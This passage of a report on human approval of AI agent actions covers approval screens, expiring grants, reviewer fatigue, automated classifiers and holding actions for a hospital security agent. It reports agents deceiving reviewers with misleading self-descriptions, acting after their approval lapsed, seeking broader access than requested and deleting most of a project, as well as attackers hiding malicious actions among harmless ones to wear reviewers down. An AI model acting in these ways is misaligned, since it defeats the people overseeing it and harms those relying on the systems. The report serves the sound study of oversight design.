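Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to act as reviewers, with 20 using each of four approval screens. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
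| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the relevant events linked and their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The last step only reorganised those facts, and its adjusted benefit was 7.9 percentage points (95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration). Reorganising them made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. These were volunteers who knew they were there to review, and half the requests they saw were unsafe, so an engineer who sees one unsafe request a year may well do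 worse. Still, reviewers took only about 20 seconds longer with the fuller screens than with the short description, which is little compared with the time it takes to wake somebody up.

Separate software, not the agent, writes the consequence statement on the last screen. It records what the agent does and which files it makes from which others, then states the combined effect without calling it a violation. In a test, the software detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. The hospital could also report when evidence is missing. If its asset list doesn't record what a machine does, the request should list the machine's function as unknown and not count the machine as harmless.

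*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested more directly whether it matters who writes the description. The 15 language models acting as reviewers caught 30% of bad requests when a compromised agent described its own action. When trusted software generated the description from the actual command, they caught 98%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because of a placeholder left in the test material. The study had no human reviewers. Its agents were also trying to deceive, so the gap would probably be smaller for an honest agent that merely wants approval.

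In that design, the agent can still explain itself, but only in a box labelled as its own untrusted account. The hospital could divide its form the same way. Software would fill in the exact action, the systems affected and the steps for undoing it, and would copy the evidence from logs that the agent can't edit. The agent would fill in the weak points, the alternatives and the forecast, because those need judgement. It could still use those fields to steer the engineer, for example by offering one sensible option beside two absurd ones, or by describing the harm of waiting in detail and the harm of acting in one word.

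A preview of the change helps with the parts that software can calculate. Zhong and colleagues built a system that holds an agent's file changes in a temporary layer until the user accepts them. They gave an agent 11 tasks in which an ordinary command secretly damaged files. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three it accepted the damage as normal, but the user could still reject the changes. The hospital can't hold back an isolation this way, because isolating a machine does nothing against an intruder until it takes effect. But it can run the command against a copy of its asset list and show the engineer which machines would go offline. That preview would include the pump controller, but it wouldn't show that a nurse on ward 6 needs a patient's allergy record.

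The reviewer's own interests can also favor approval. An engineer who refuses a request may have to stay up and watch the intrusion instead of going back to bed. Approving is also better for the engineer's career if the hospital judges its security staff by how many intrusions they contain and somebody else handles the complaints about disconnected wards. None of these experiments varied what reviewers stood to gain, so the size of the effect is unknown. A simple precaution is to also send requests that affect a ward to the night manager, who will have to deal with the consequences if the records go offline.

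### The grant

A grant is the authority that an approval confers, including its limits and end date. If the engineer approves the request for 12 workstations, the agent may isolate those 12 for an hour. The approval gives the agent no new authority over the pump controller and doesn't let it isolate 17 machines whenever it chooses.

Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, shows how software can hold an agent to this. The agents in the paper manage Kubernetes, a system for running programs across groups of machines. They can't reach those machines directly, so every command goes through a gateway. If a command needs approval, the gateway suspends it and shows a human reviewer the requester, the reason, the exact details and a preview of the change. The approval includes a hash, a short code calculated from the tool and all its settings. If the agent changes any setting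 afterwards, the hash no longer matches and the approval is invalid. The approval also expires, so the agent can't save it for later.

In the paper's example, an alert reports errors in a shop's checkout service, the agent proposes restarting it, and an on-call engineer approves. Kubernetes then checks the command again against fixed rules, which forbid an agent to shut a service down completely or delete it, even with approval. The hospital could protect the pump controller in the same way, so that a tired engineer couldn't approve its isolation with one tap. The paper presents a design and reports no measurements.

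Real products have failed at both parts of this mechanism. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security notices about flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In 12 of them, the product could carry out an action that the approval didn't cover. In the other five, the approval remained valid after the facts behind it changed, such as when somebody rewrote an approved script or tightened a policy.

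An exact grant can become outdated during an attack because the intruder keeps moving. By the time the engineer approves the list of 12, two more workstations may show the same signs, and the agent must ask again. *ZeroGate* (2026), a design for single-use approvals, still requires a new approval if the content of the action changes. Kodathala and colleagues let the reviewer leave a chosen detail open within a stated bound, up to a maximum number of uses and until an end time. The engineer could then approve the isolation of any workstation in the segment that shows the listed signs, up to 15 in total and until 03:15. This avoids a second request, but it relies on the agent's reading of the signs, which the engineer was supposed to check. It makes sense for ordinary workstations but not for clinical servers.

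### Why the grant should end

The grant needs two time limits. One sets how long the agent has to act on the approval, because the step the engineer approved made sense at 02:25 but may not at 04:00. The other sets how long the isolation may last. If the isolation ended automatically, an infected machine might rejoin the network, so the grant should also name who decides whether to reconnect it.

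An approval should end at a set time, or earlier if the task is complete or the reason for it has gone. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "authorization decay" for permission that becomes stale or excessive as work proceeds. If the contractor phones at 02:35 and explains the log-ins, there is no longer a reason to isolate the 12 workstations, and the grant should end then rather than at 03:15.

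Something other than the agent has to enforce the end of an approval, because agents often don't. Santos-Grueiro gave five models the authorisation rules for a set of tasks, then changed a fact their authority depended on. When they weren't notified, all five usually finished the task anyway, even when they could have looked up the change. A timely notice stopped nearly all unauthorised actions by three of the models and fewer by the other two. In a coding test, agents tried to publish to a live system 12 times after losing approval. All 12 attempts succeeded when the system checked only that the files were current, and none did when it also checked the approval. The hospital's console should therefore check the grant at the moment it isolates a machine, even if the agent has just read it.

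When the grant ends, the agent returns to its former limit of five. Otherwise each emergency would leave the limit a little higher without anyone deciding that the hospital wanted a more powerful agent. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual design for an operating system, ties each permission to one agent, one task and one chain of requests, so an agent can't carry it over to the next task. Agents can help write new capabilities in that design but can't give themselves any while running.

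An approval also shouldn't count as a precedent. AuthorizationBench showed that an old permission that no longer applies can lead an agent to overstep. Hearing "you approved this last month" could influence a reviewer in the same way, even if that approval is irrelevant because last month's machines were all in an empty office. The hospital should still keep a record of each decision. Zhao and colleagues propose recording who confirmed the action, what the confirmation covered and which version of the policy applied. If the record shows that engineers approve the same expansion every week, the hospital can raise the limit at a daytime meeting with the clinicians present.

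### Would it be better to decide in advance?

A raised limit is a standing permission, a rule written in advance that covers every later case of a certain kind. Its author can decide calmly but doesn't know the case, whereas the engineer who gives a one-off approval can find out tonight who is using the three workstations on ward 6. A standing rule can also be a refusal, and then no wording in a request can talk anybody out of it. (Emergency steps approved in advance are a form of standing permission, which a later section covers.)

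In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people protect themselves better by writing such rules. Yan registered the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the actions that a model passed to them. The third group began by writing four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

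| | Case by case | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the person was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who decided case by case (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan first assigned people to groups at random, then recruited more for the rules group alone to even out the numbers. In the initial random sample, the gap from case-by-case approval was larger, at 25.0 points (9.8 to 40.2), though only 16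 people in that sample had written rules. Both estimates indicate that the rules didn't help, but neither measures the harm very precisely.

The rules seem to have failed mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which sent most of the overreach back to them to decide during the day. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went through in this group, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For private data, "never" would have blocked all the overreach without stopping anything the day's goals required, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

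It's less clear why people with their own rules approved more often when asked. Those who most distrusted an action may already have forbidden it, which would leave the more willing people to answer the requests. Writing the rules may also have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan's analysis can't separate these explanations.

Some of the approved overreach may have been welcome, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone in all three groups allowed. Other approvals are harder to excuse. In 56 cases, a participant had said beforehand that the assistant should never take an action like the one it later requested, but had set the rule to "ask". They approved the request in 24 of those cases. People who know in advance that they want to refuse an action should set a rule against it, because they may approve it when the assistant asks.

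### Rules written by specialists

A hospital's rules would come from security staff, who know what their systems do and could write much narrower rules than the participants' "deleting things". Podala Narasimha's sample policy, for example, lets the agent read anything within its assigned areas. In development systems, where a mistake affects only programmers, the agent can change running services without approval, but in production it needs approval. It can never delete anything in production. Unlike the participants' rules, these rules settle most decisions in advance.

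Expertise doesn't guarantee good rules, though. Several coding agents come with ready-made filters, some with more than a hundred rules, that professionals presumably wrote. Filters that checked a command's wording instead of its effect still contributed to 52 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, because an agent can delete a file with many different commands. Fixed policies poorly suited to the task contributed to 130. Some were too loose, and others were so strict that people switched them off. One user disabled deletion protection so an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

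Zhong and colleagues conclude that policies fixed in advance don't suit agents whose tasks keep changing. Their conclusion applies less to the hospital's agent, which chooses from a short list of actions instead of writing its own commands. But an attacker will look for situations that the rules don't cover, and specialists can't list all of those, just as they can't list every program a coding agent might run.

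Yan's figures therefore shouldn't be used to predict results for a security team. The distinction between rules that settle a decision and rules that only postpone it probably still applies, because an "ask" rule written by an expert still leaves the decision to an engineer woken by a phone call. The hospital could test its own rules by applying them to last year's incidents and counting how many expansions they would have allowed, refused or sent to a person. If nearly all would have gone to a person, the rules mostly describe how to ask and settle very little in advance.

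## How too many requests wear reviewers out

An "ask" rule protects the hospital only if somebody reads the request properly. An engineer who gets one request a month probably will, but one who has already answered forty tonight may approve the next one unread or ignore it. This decline in a reviewer's attention as requests or alarms accumulate is alert fatigue, also called approval fatigue when it involves permission requests.

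The two names tend to go with opposite mistakes. Tired analysts learn to dismiss security alarms because most are false, whereas tired users learn to approve permission requests because most are harmless. A request from the hospital's agent is both an alarm and a permission request, so the engineer could make either mistake, by dismissing a real intrusion as another false alarm or by approving the isolation of the pump controller as another routine step.

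### Why most alarms are false

Most alarms can be false even when the detector is very accurate. Suppose the hospital's monitoring software examines 100,000 events, 100 of which belong to an attack. If it catches 99% of the attack events and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it raises 99 true alarms and 999 false ones.

- Out of 100 attack events, it flags 99.
- Out of 99,900 harmless events, it flags 999.

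Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, or about 9%. In general, let *p* be the share of events that belong to attacks, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless events that it flags. The share of alarms that are real is then

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Catching every attack event would raise this share only to 9.1%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate *f* from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%. Reducing false alarms would therefore improve the use of the reviewer's attention far more than catching the last few attacks.

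The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while forgetting how rare attacks are. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 publications, describes the rarity of attacks as a main cause of alert fatigue. It cites one large operations centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

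*Cutting the Fuse* (2025), a paper on blocking attacks, reports second-hand that a typical company's operations centre gets more than 17,000 alerts a week, over 51% of them false. That is about 100 alerts an hour, day and night. The two sources give very different figures for how many alerts matter, perhaps because they count differently. An alert can correctly report that somebody scanned the network or broke a rule without being part of an attack.

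The same arithmetic applies to the agent's own requests. Suppose the hospital's agent checks once a minute whether its mandate is still sufficient and wrongly concludes 1% of the time that it isn't. It will send about 14 needless requests a day to an engineer who may see a real emergency only a few times a year.

### How people cope with the load

According to Ndichu and colleagues, analysts who can't read every alert write blanket rules that hide whole classes of alerts, skim by severity, or rely too heavily on the score the software assigned. An intruder who knows this can try to trigger only alerts too low in severity for analysts to open. *CORTEX* (2025), a design for AI agents that sort alerts, cites the breach at the American retailer Target as a case where warnings from security software were lost among too many other alerts.

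Ndichu and colleagues propose measuring fatigue in three ways: how many harmless alerts analysts treat as malicious, how many alerts nobody investigates, and how far accuracy falls during a shift. A hospital could track the same figures for escalation requests. The survey's evidence for falling accuracy comes largely from analysts' accounts of their own work, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is.

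Doctors and nurses also get alert fatigue, from clinical software that warns them about such things as a patient's prescriptions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite a 2017 study by Ancker and colleagues of how workload and repeated alerts affect fatigue in one such system, and take from it the idea of tracking how often people accept a system's suggestions as they tire. The comparison with network defence is loose, because a clinician usually knows the patient, while the engineer at 02:10 may know nothing about ward 6.

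Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they became less careful with permission requests over time, clicked through familiar ones, and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. Some users switch on automatic approval, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to the hundreds of prompts users would otherwise have to answer in a session. Software that relaxes its rules after a long run of approvals would therefore treat approvals given out of tiredness as evidence of trust.

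Programmers who review code from AI agents provide the best long-term data. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes from agents, with 11,429 reviews in all over about seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

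Yu and colleagues ruled out some innocent explanations. Later code changes were no smaller, a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, and approvals of human programmers' code in the same projects fell over the period. But they didn't measure code quality, and the agents received updates during those months, so reviewers may have been right to approve more. The fall in comments is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a reviewer who approves a change has less to comment on. Most reviews still didn't end in approval.

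### Anthropic's test of 1,053 reviewers

Anthropic's August 2026 study, the source of the 13.6% in earlier sections, directly measured whether reviewers stop dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

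The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 89% of the same commands. The share that the testers stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports how often each caught what the other missed, and subtraction gives the remaining cells of the table.

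| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both reviewers would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. If the testers' successes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. The commands auto mode missed seem to have been hard for people to catch too, so the human check added very little where the hospital would need it most.

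Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so most of the failure was there from the start. The later drop in the share they stopped, from 17% to 5%, looks like fatigue. A hospital that cut its requests to a handful would avoid that drop but could still have a poor reviewer.

The fall may also have another cause. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If the timing wasn't random, the people who had seen 50 prompts by then may have included more fast clickers who would have approved the command at any point.

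The testers worked in a test environment where their own projects were not at risk, so they had less reason to read carefully. All the work was coding. An outside vendor ran the sessions, but Anthropic chose the comparison and was assessing its own product just before making it the default. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks through planted instructions.

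Yan's participants did much better when they decided on every action, blocking about 60% of the overreach. But they read plain-language descriptions of everyday tasks, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. Anthropic's testers read commands and saw only one dangerous command among many harmless ones. The 13.6% was therefore specific to a particular setting and isn't a fixed limit on human reviewers.

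Yan's results also show that fewer requests don't automatically make people more careful. Participants approved slightly more of the overreaching actions when a model had already handled some of the routine ones. The groups were small, and the sessions lasted about 11 minutes, probably too short for fatigue to matter much.

In ordinary use of Claude Code, people refuse 3% of single permission requests but 39% of plans that the agent presents for approval. This suggests people engage more with plans, but it doesn't show that they catch more danger in them. A user may reject a safe plan because it solves the wrong problem, whereas users have no reason to object to most single commands. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, often one broad enough to permit almost anything.

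Anthropic also compared sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users had also chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan built a simple model of what fatigue does to a system that asks for approval. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on ℓ, the number of requests so far, and on *C*, the number the reviewer can handle before tiring:

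*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − *C*))

With *C* = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request. Each request after that lowers the chance of catching one by 0.02, so the chance is 0.5 at the 50th request. It falls to 0.2 at the 65th and stays there.

Each extra request gives the reviewer a chance to catch something, but leaves less attention for later requests. Suppose the hospital's agent considers 100 actions in a night, ten of them dangerous, and can roughly rank all 100 by risk. The table uses Turan's formula with *C* = 25 and assumes that the dangerous actions arrive evenly among the requests.

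| The agent asks about | Dangerous actions among them | Reviewer's average chance of catching one | Dangerous actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 25 riskiest | 7 | 1.00 | 7.0 |
| The 40 riskiest | 9 | 0.94 | 8.5 |
| All 100 | 10 | 0.56 | 5.6 |

If the agent asks about every action, the reviewer sees all ten dangerous ones but is too tired to stop nearly half of them. One dangerous action goes through without review if the agent asks about only 40, but the reviewer stays alert for the other nine.

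This depends on how well the agent ranks actions by risk. If its risk estimates were worthless, the 40 requests would contain only about four dangerous actions, and the reviewer would catch 3.8 of them. Asking about everything would then be safer, despite the fatigue. Before a hospital cuts the number of requests, it should know that its agent can tell risky actions from routine ones. An attacker who supplies some of the evidence can make the ranking worse.

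Turan ran the model on the 125 coding-agent actions from the earlier discussion of triggers. The best policy there was to ask about almost everything, but that calculation assumed a reviewer who never makes mistakes. When the reviewer gets tired, the best policy is to ask about fewer actions.

| Reviewer's capacity *C* | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through when asking about everything |
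|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Even the safest policy, which asks about 64% of actions, sends the reviewer 80 requests in a session of 125 actions. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is missing four in five dangerous actions by the end of the session. Doubling that capacity to 50 reduces the damage more than choosing the best share of actions to ask about does.

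All of these results come from a simulation, and Turan chose the numbers in the formula without fitting them to data from real people. The model produces its main result because it assumes that reviewers tire. It also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, which Anthropic's testers were not, and it leaves out recovery through rest. Turan labeled two-thirds of the 125 actions dangerous, a far higher share than a hospital would see.

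Turan also measured how far three reviewers agreed on what is risky. The reviewers were language models playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict character. Their kappa was 0.52, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe, while the cautious one labelled 45 safe. This illustrates how tolerance for risk changes the answer, but it is weak evidence of how often two hospital engineers would disagree.

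An attacker can exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, a very cautious system that sent 88% of routine actions to a human let the attack through 40% of the time when there were 50 harmless actions, and up to about 80% of the time when there were more. A system that sent only 26% stopped every attack until the attacker had sent about 100 harmless actions, but by 250 it did no better than the cautious system. Asking less often means the attacker needs more harmless actions, but it doesn't stop one who can easily generate false alarms.

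### Comparing the remedies

The hospital can send the engineer fewer requests, make each one more worthwhile, or look after the person who reads them.

| Remedy | What the hospital could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of requests | Let the agent send at most three requests a night | An attacker can use up the budget before the real intrusion |
| Grouping | Put similar machines into one request | One careless tap approves the whole group |
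| Review of whole plans | Show the engineer the full containment plan before it starts | The agent may depart from the plan, or the intruder may make it obsolete |
| Planted test items | Occasionally send a fake request that the engineer should refuse | The engineer may take a real request for a test |
| Rotation of staff | Share requests among several engineers | A newcomer may not know the network |
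| Automated first review | Have separate software check requests first | The software may reject a request the hospital needs |

A request budget follows most directly from Turan's model, but using it up must not give the agent more freedom to act. The agent must then either leave its measures as they are or ask another engineer. If the budget often runs out, the mandate is probably too narrow or the agent reacts too readily, and people can correct either during the day. The budget should also account for the other notifications on the engineer's phone. If the agent asks twice a week but the monitoring software raises 30 alarms a night, limiting the agent's requests will help little. A separate ringtone for escalation requests might help more.

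Grouping reduces the number of requests without leaving anything out. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and present it for review as one set of changes. A protective agent must present the complete proposal before it acts. The engineer should be able to remove single machines from the proposal. Otherwise, if one of 12 proposed isolations is harmful, the engineer would have to refuse eleven good ones or approve the harmful one. Turan's model would overstate the benefit of grouping because it treats a request for 12 machines as no more tiring than a request for one.

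Whole plans show the engineer where the agent is heading, and the 39% refusal rate is the best sign that people read them. But Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed an agent would do what its plan said. The hospital needs software outside the agent to compare each step with the approved plan, because the engineer has reviewed only a description of the actions.

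Of these remedies, only planted test items measure whether the engineer would stop a bad request. Mitchell and colleagues call them canaries and suggest that an engineer who misses one could be given a break, a change of duty or retraining. Approving a canary must have no effect on the network. Reliable measurement takes time. If engineers refuse 12 of 20 canaries in a year, their true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The hospital must also decide what managers may do with the results. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people adapt to whatever it measures. Engineers who fear a bad appraisal could pass every test by refusing anything unusual, including the isolations the hospital needs.

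Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having somebody check long runs of approvals. Rotation helps with habits that form over months, but reviewers who tire within one night need breaks and shorter shifts. These measures are harder to arrange at a small hospital, which may have only one engineer on call. A replacement from another site wouldn't know that log-ins resembling an intrusion come from a contractor.

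Reviewers can also lose skills they don't practise, and rest won't restore them. Mitchell and colleagues draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", the argument that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in. They recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI. For the hospital's engineers, that could mean investigating one old incident a month from the raw logs. The paper collects proposals but reports no experiment, and nobody seems to have compared how well these remedies work for a protective agent's requests.

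Most evidence on automated first review comes from sorting alerts, and it conflicts. *CORTEX* cites a system that learns from analysts' past decisions and closes harmless alerts, reportedly missing few attacks. In the simulated operations centre of *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a language model closed about 90% of the false alerts, but also 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts that showed an attack. This removed 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks from the analysts' queue. Software that screens the hospital's requests should therefore be able to send one back for more evidence or mark it as doubtful, but not delete it without a person seeing it.

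### Can an automated reviewer approve new authority?

In auto mode, an Anthropic classifier decides whether to approve the agent's actions, instead of the user. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to argue for approval. A fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user.

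| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreach missed (of 52 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Adding the second stage raises the miss rate because it clears some actions that the first stage had rightly flagged. Anthropic accepts this because, when overreach is rare, the second stage makes a block much more likely to be justified. If one action in 1,000 is overreach, about 17% of blocks would be justified with both stages, against only about 1% with the fast stage alone. The two-stage miss rate, also 17%, is based on 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

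For routine actions within an agent's authority, the evidence favours an automated reviewer like auto mode over a person who has clicked through fifty prompts. The argument for also letting it review requests for new authority is that it can recognise when an agent is expanding its access. In an incident inside Anthropic, somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode caught the mismatch, which an engineer handling the same request at the end of a long night might have missed.

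Anthropic's auto mode is weakest at judging what the user has authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user's consent covered the action. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on tasks with deliberately unclear limits and found that it also let some overreach through. Anthropic says auto mode can't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and a hospital network fits that description.

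Like any second AI, an automated reviewer, however accurate, has no authority to weigh the disruption on ward 6 against the intrusion unless the hospital grants it. The hospital could do so in advance, for example by letting the software approve measures on up to 15 ordinary workstations when logs that the agent can't edit confirm the signs of intrusion. The software would then only check whether the conditions people had set were met.

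In Anthropic's test, people approved 86% of dangerous commands, which suggests that reviewers facing a stream of routine prompts don't weigh each one. Requests for new authority should therefore be few enough for the engineer to think about each one. The result doesn't show that a classifier would decide these requests better, because Anthropic tested both people and the classifier on dangerous commands, not on requests for new authority. Until somebody tests both on such requests, the hospital can let software reject or return them but should leave approval to a person. The engineer also needs a way to see and overrule rejections.

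*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of research designs and commercial agents, finds that users often have to choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer they have little or no control over. Auto mode lets customers change which systems it trusts, what it blocks and which exceptions it makes. The hospital would need at least that much control to list its clinical servers.

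A good filter also means the engineer sees fewer bad requests. Suppose 10 of every 100 requests are bad and the software stops 89% of those without rejecting any good ones. Only about one in 80 of the requests that reach the engineer will then be bad, so approving everything will almost always seem to work. Planted test items therefore become more valuable once the hospital installs a filter. The engineer should also record a first judgement before seeing the software's assessment, because people tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

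## What the agent may do while it waits

The hospital's agent sends its request at 02:10, and even an engineer who responds promptly may need until 02:25 to phone the contractor and decide. The intruder can use those 15 minutes, but the agent can take a holding action, which is a limited, reversible step within its existing authority that contains harm until a human decides.

Doing nothing while it waits also affects which machines the intruder reaches next, and can even remove protection. If the hospital's agent stopped all activity until it had an answer, nobody would read new alerts, and the isolations already in force might lapse. A waiting agent should therefore keep its current measures in place and continue monitoring.

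### Five tests for a holding action

A step counts as a holding action only if it passes all of these tests:

- **Authority:** the mandate already allows it.
- **Reversibility:** staff can undo it within a time that the hospital has tested.
- **Expiry:** it ends at a set time unless somebody renews it.
- **Narrowness:** it does less than the step the agent has asked to take.
- **Choice:** the reviewer can still approve or refuse, and the answer still makes a difference.

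Having authority for a step isn't enough to justify taking it while waiting, because a mandate written for ordinary incidents may include steps that settle the question before a human can answer it. If the hospital had authorized its agent to wipe infected workstations, the agent could wipe one at 02:12, and an engineer who wanted to examine it at 02:25 would be too late.

*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) adapts rules for self-driving cars to network defence and suggests ways to measure two of these properties. Every reversible action needs an undo procedure that staff have rehearsed and can finish within a time budget. If a rehearsal fails or takes too long, the agent loses its authority until staff have tested the procedure again. Kang and colleagues also estimate the chance that a qualified person can override the agent in time, using records such as how quickly staff acknowledged earlier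 alerts. Suppose the hospital's engineers acknowledged six of their last ten alerts within 15 minutes. If a step becomes hard to undo after 15 minutes, they would have a real choice only about 60% of the time.

The table applies the tests to six steps the hospital's agent might consider at 02:10, after asking to isolate 12 workstations.

| Step | Authority | Reversibility | Expiry | Narrowness | Choice |
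|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the same logs every minute | Pass | Pass | Needs a timer | Pass | Pass |
| Save copies of those logs | Pass | Pass | Needs a deletion date | Pass | Pass |
| Isolate one workstation | Pass for the first five, fail for a sixth | Pass | Needs a timer | Pass | Pass |
| Slow traffic across the segment | Fail | Pass for ordinary workstations | Needs a timer | Depends on how much | Pass |
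| Disable the account the intruder is using | Fail | Usually a pass | Needs a timer | Depends on who else needs it | Fail if staff need it for recovery |
| Shut down the segment | Fail | Fail, because of the pumps | Needs a timer | Fail | Fail |

Closer monitoring is the easiest step to justify. *DeepStage* (2026), a design for a trained defence agent, treats more detailed logging, malware scans and comparing alerts as passive steps that don't disrupt operations. A hospital should be more careful, since a scan could slow an old clinical machine, and more detailed logs may contain patient data that the agent has no authority to read. Collecting evidence can also expose patient data. Copying logs the agent already reads is harmless, but a copy of a workstation's memory may include whatever patient record was open.

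An agent that has used all five isolations has none left to use while it waits. The hospital could tell it to keep one or two in reserve, or authorise a few extra isolations that it may use only while a request is pending.

The agent is not allowed to slow traffic while it waits, because it would have to change firewall rules. The hospital could reasonably authorise this in advance for ordinary workstations, where staff could probably keep working while large transfers out of the network took much longer.

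Disabling an account can do more harm than it seems to. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence agent that combines fixed rules with a language model. It concludes that no automated system can safely reset the password of a Windows network's main administrator account during an attack, because the password may be stored in services, scheduled tasks and saved sessions across the network, and staff also use the account to recover the network. Disabling the account would raise a similar problem, because the engineer might need it to reverse the agent's other steps.

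Adding a time limit doesn't make the segment shutdown acceptable, because the shutdown goes further than what the agent asked to do and leaves the engineer to decide only when to reconnect.

Letting containment expire also has a drawback. Boboila and colleagues note that lifting it too early lets an attacker return with a stolen password, while keeping it indefinitely disrupts more and more work. The agent can't reliably tell when it is safe to lift containment, because a stolen password still works after every other trace of the theft has gone. The timer should therefore be long enough for a person to answer, and the engineer should see when it will run out.

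### Reversible steps that cause irreversible harm

*SENTINEL-RL* requires its agent to write a reversal script for every action it proposes and attach it to the incident ticket, so that an analyst can undo the action with one click. The script restores the network settings, but not what people lost in the meantime. Ending a live session counts as reversible in this design, yet a user who logs back in may have lost unsaved work.

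The pump controller shows the difference more clearly. The risk to patients before staff reconnect it depends on how the pumps work without it. They might keep running at their last setting, which is safe until a nurse needs to change the dose. But if their alarms reach the nurses' station over the network, a pump could run empty without anyone hearing its alarm.

Staff also need to count the whole time a machine is offline, not just the time it takes to reconnect. If the engineer first sees the message after 25 minutes and reconnecting takes two, the machine has been offline for 27 minutes. Ghanem's version of the reversibility test accounts for this by requiring that people can reverse an action within a time the organisation can tolerate, which might be an hour for a ward computer at night but may be no time at all for the pump controller.

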